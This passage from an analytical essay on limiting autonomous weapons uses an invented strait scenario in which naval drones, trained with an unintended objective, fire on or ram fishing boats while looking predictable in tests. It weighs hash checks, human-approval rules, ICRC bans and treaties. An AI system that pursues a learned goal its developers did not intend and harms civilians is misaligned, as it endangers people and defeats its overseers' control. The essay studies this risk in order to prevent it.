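Inspectors could still check that every drone carried the policy the engineers had tested, without reading the policy itself. They would calculate a hash of the tested policy, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash from each drone. This would catch a secret replacement, provided the inspectors could trust the drone's computer to report the right file. It wouldn't reveal the policy's objective, because a faulty policy would also match if it was the one the engineers had tested.

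Physical limits are easier to verify than limits in software. Inspectors can count missile tubes, measure fuel tanks and test a timer that cuts power to the launcher. Physical limits also don't depend on what a weapon has learned, which is a strong argument for putting them in an agreement first. But like software, they could be changed quickly once a crisis began, since a navy might fit more missiles in an afternoon.

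Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for formal limits, since governments are still working out how they want to use military AI. They present confidence-building measures, which rely more on openness and cooperation than on agreed reductions, as another tool that worked well in the Cold War. Sharing test procedures or accident reports would be such a measure. A rival that had read about earlier faults of this kind would have some reason to believe that a new incident was also a fault, though neither measure would prove what a weapon had learned.

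### The case for a ban

A ban could stop the chain before the first shot. Fujimoto and Benz report that Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend banning the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. If an officer had to approve every shot in the invented strait, the drones would keep sending requests to fire at fishing boats. The officer would presumably refuse, and the requests would reveal the fault. The drones would not start a gun battle, but they would still have the wrong objective and could still ram boats or block their path.

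Whether a rule requiring human control would stop the invented drones depends on what control means. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO speaks of appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. The rule would probably stop the drones if control means approving each attack, but if it means choosing where and when to send them, as Deveraux argues, their owner has already complied.

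Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit targets, duration, area and scale, and require supervision with a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The ban on unpredictable weapons directly addresses the risk that training gives a weapon a goal its developers didn't intend, but such a weapon can look entirely predictable in tests. The ban would work only if a state had to show that its weapon was predictable and could not rely on the absence of known failures.

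Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. After the CCW stopped short of banning anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states went outside it and negotiated a complete ban, the Ottawa Convention, in 1997. The convention made the mines disreputable even though China, Russia and the United States never joined. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would similarly not cover the rivalries in which a misread closure would be most dangerous.

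### Military advantage and existing law

Opponents of limits argue that limits would put a state at a disadvantage in battle. Jamming, for example, could disable any drone that needs permission for each shot or disarms itself when it loses contact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports the view that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

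The objection is serious, but it applies much more to some limits than to others. A rule against firing on anything more than 3 km from a merchant ship would give defenders less time to stop boats packed with explosives, but would do little other harm, because those boats have to reach the ship. Against boats with missiles that fly 10 km, the same rule could lose the convoy, because the attackers would never need to come within 3 km. Requiring an officer to read the records before reloading takes perhaps an hour per drone. Owners also have selfish reasons to accept some limits, since drones that use up their missiles on fishing boats have fewer left to defend the convoy.

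Reciprocal limits matter more for some links than for others. A navy that installs a timer reduces the harm from its own faulty weapons even if its rival does nothing. But a promise to withdraw weapons after a complaint is of little use unless the rival knows about it and believes it.

Commercial suppliers can also impose limits through contracts. According to Liang, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its models from fully autonomous weapons. Such terms could keep a company's language model out of a weapon, but they would not affect a steering policy that a navy had trained itself.

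Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient has some merit. The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilian fishing boats, whether the cause is a bad sensor, a bad objective or a bad order. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons for legality before using them. A new treaty that only repeated these duties would not make the drones in the invented strait safer.

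Supporters of a treaty reply that lawmakers did not have automated targeting in mind when they wrote those rules. Human Rights Watch has also warned of gaps in accountability. Emergent goals are a clear example, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and nobody intended the drones to attack fishermen. The owner's government could still owe compensation, but convicting any individual might be impossible.

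Both sides in this dispute are mainly concerned with civilians, but much of what could escalate a crisis is lawful. Once a war has begun, warships, military radars and submarines are all legitimate targets, and a drone that attacked only those could comply with every rule on distinguishing soldiers from civilians. By contrast, the 1972 agreement restrained American and Soviet captains from manoeuvres that frightened the other side, whether or not any law forbade them.
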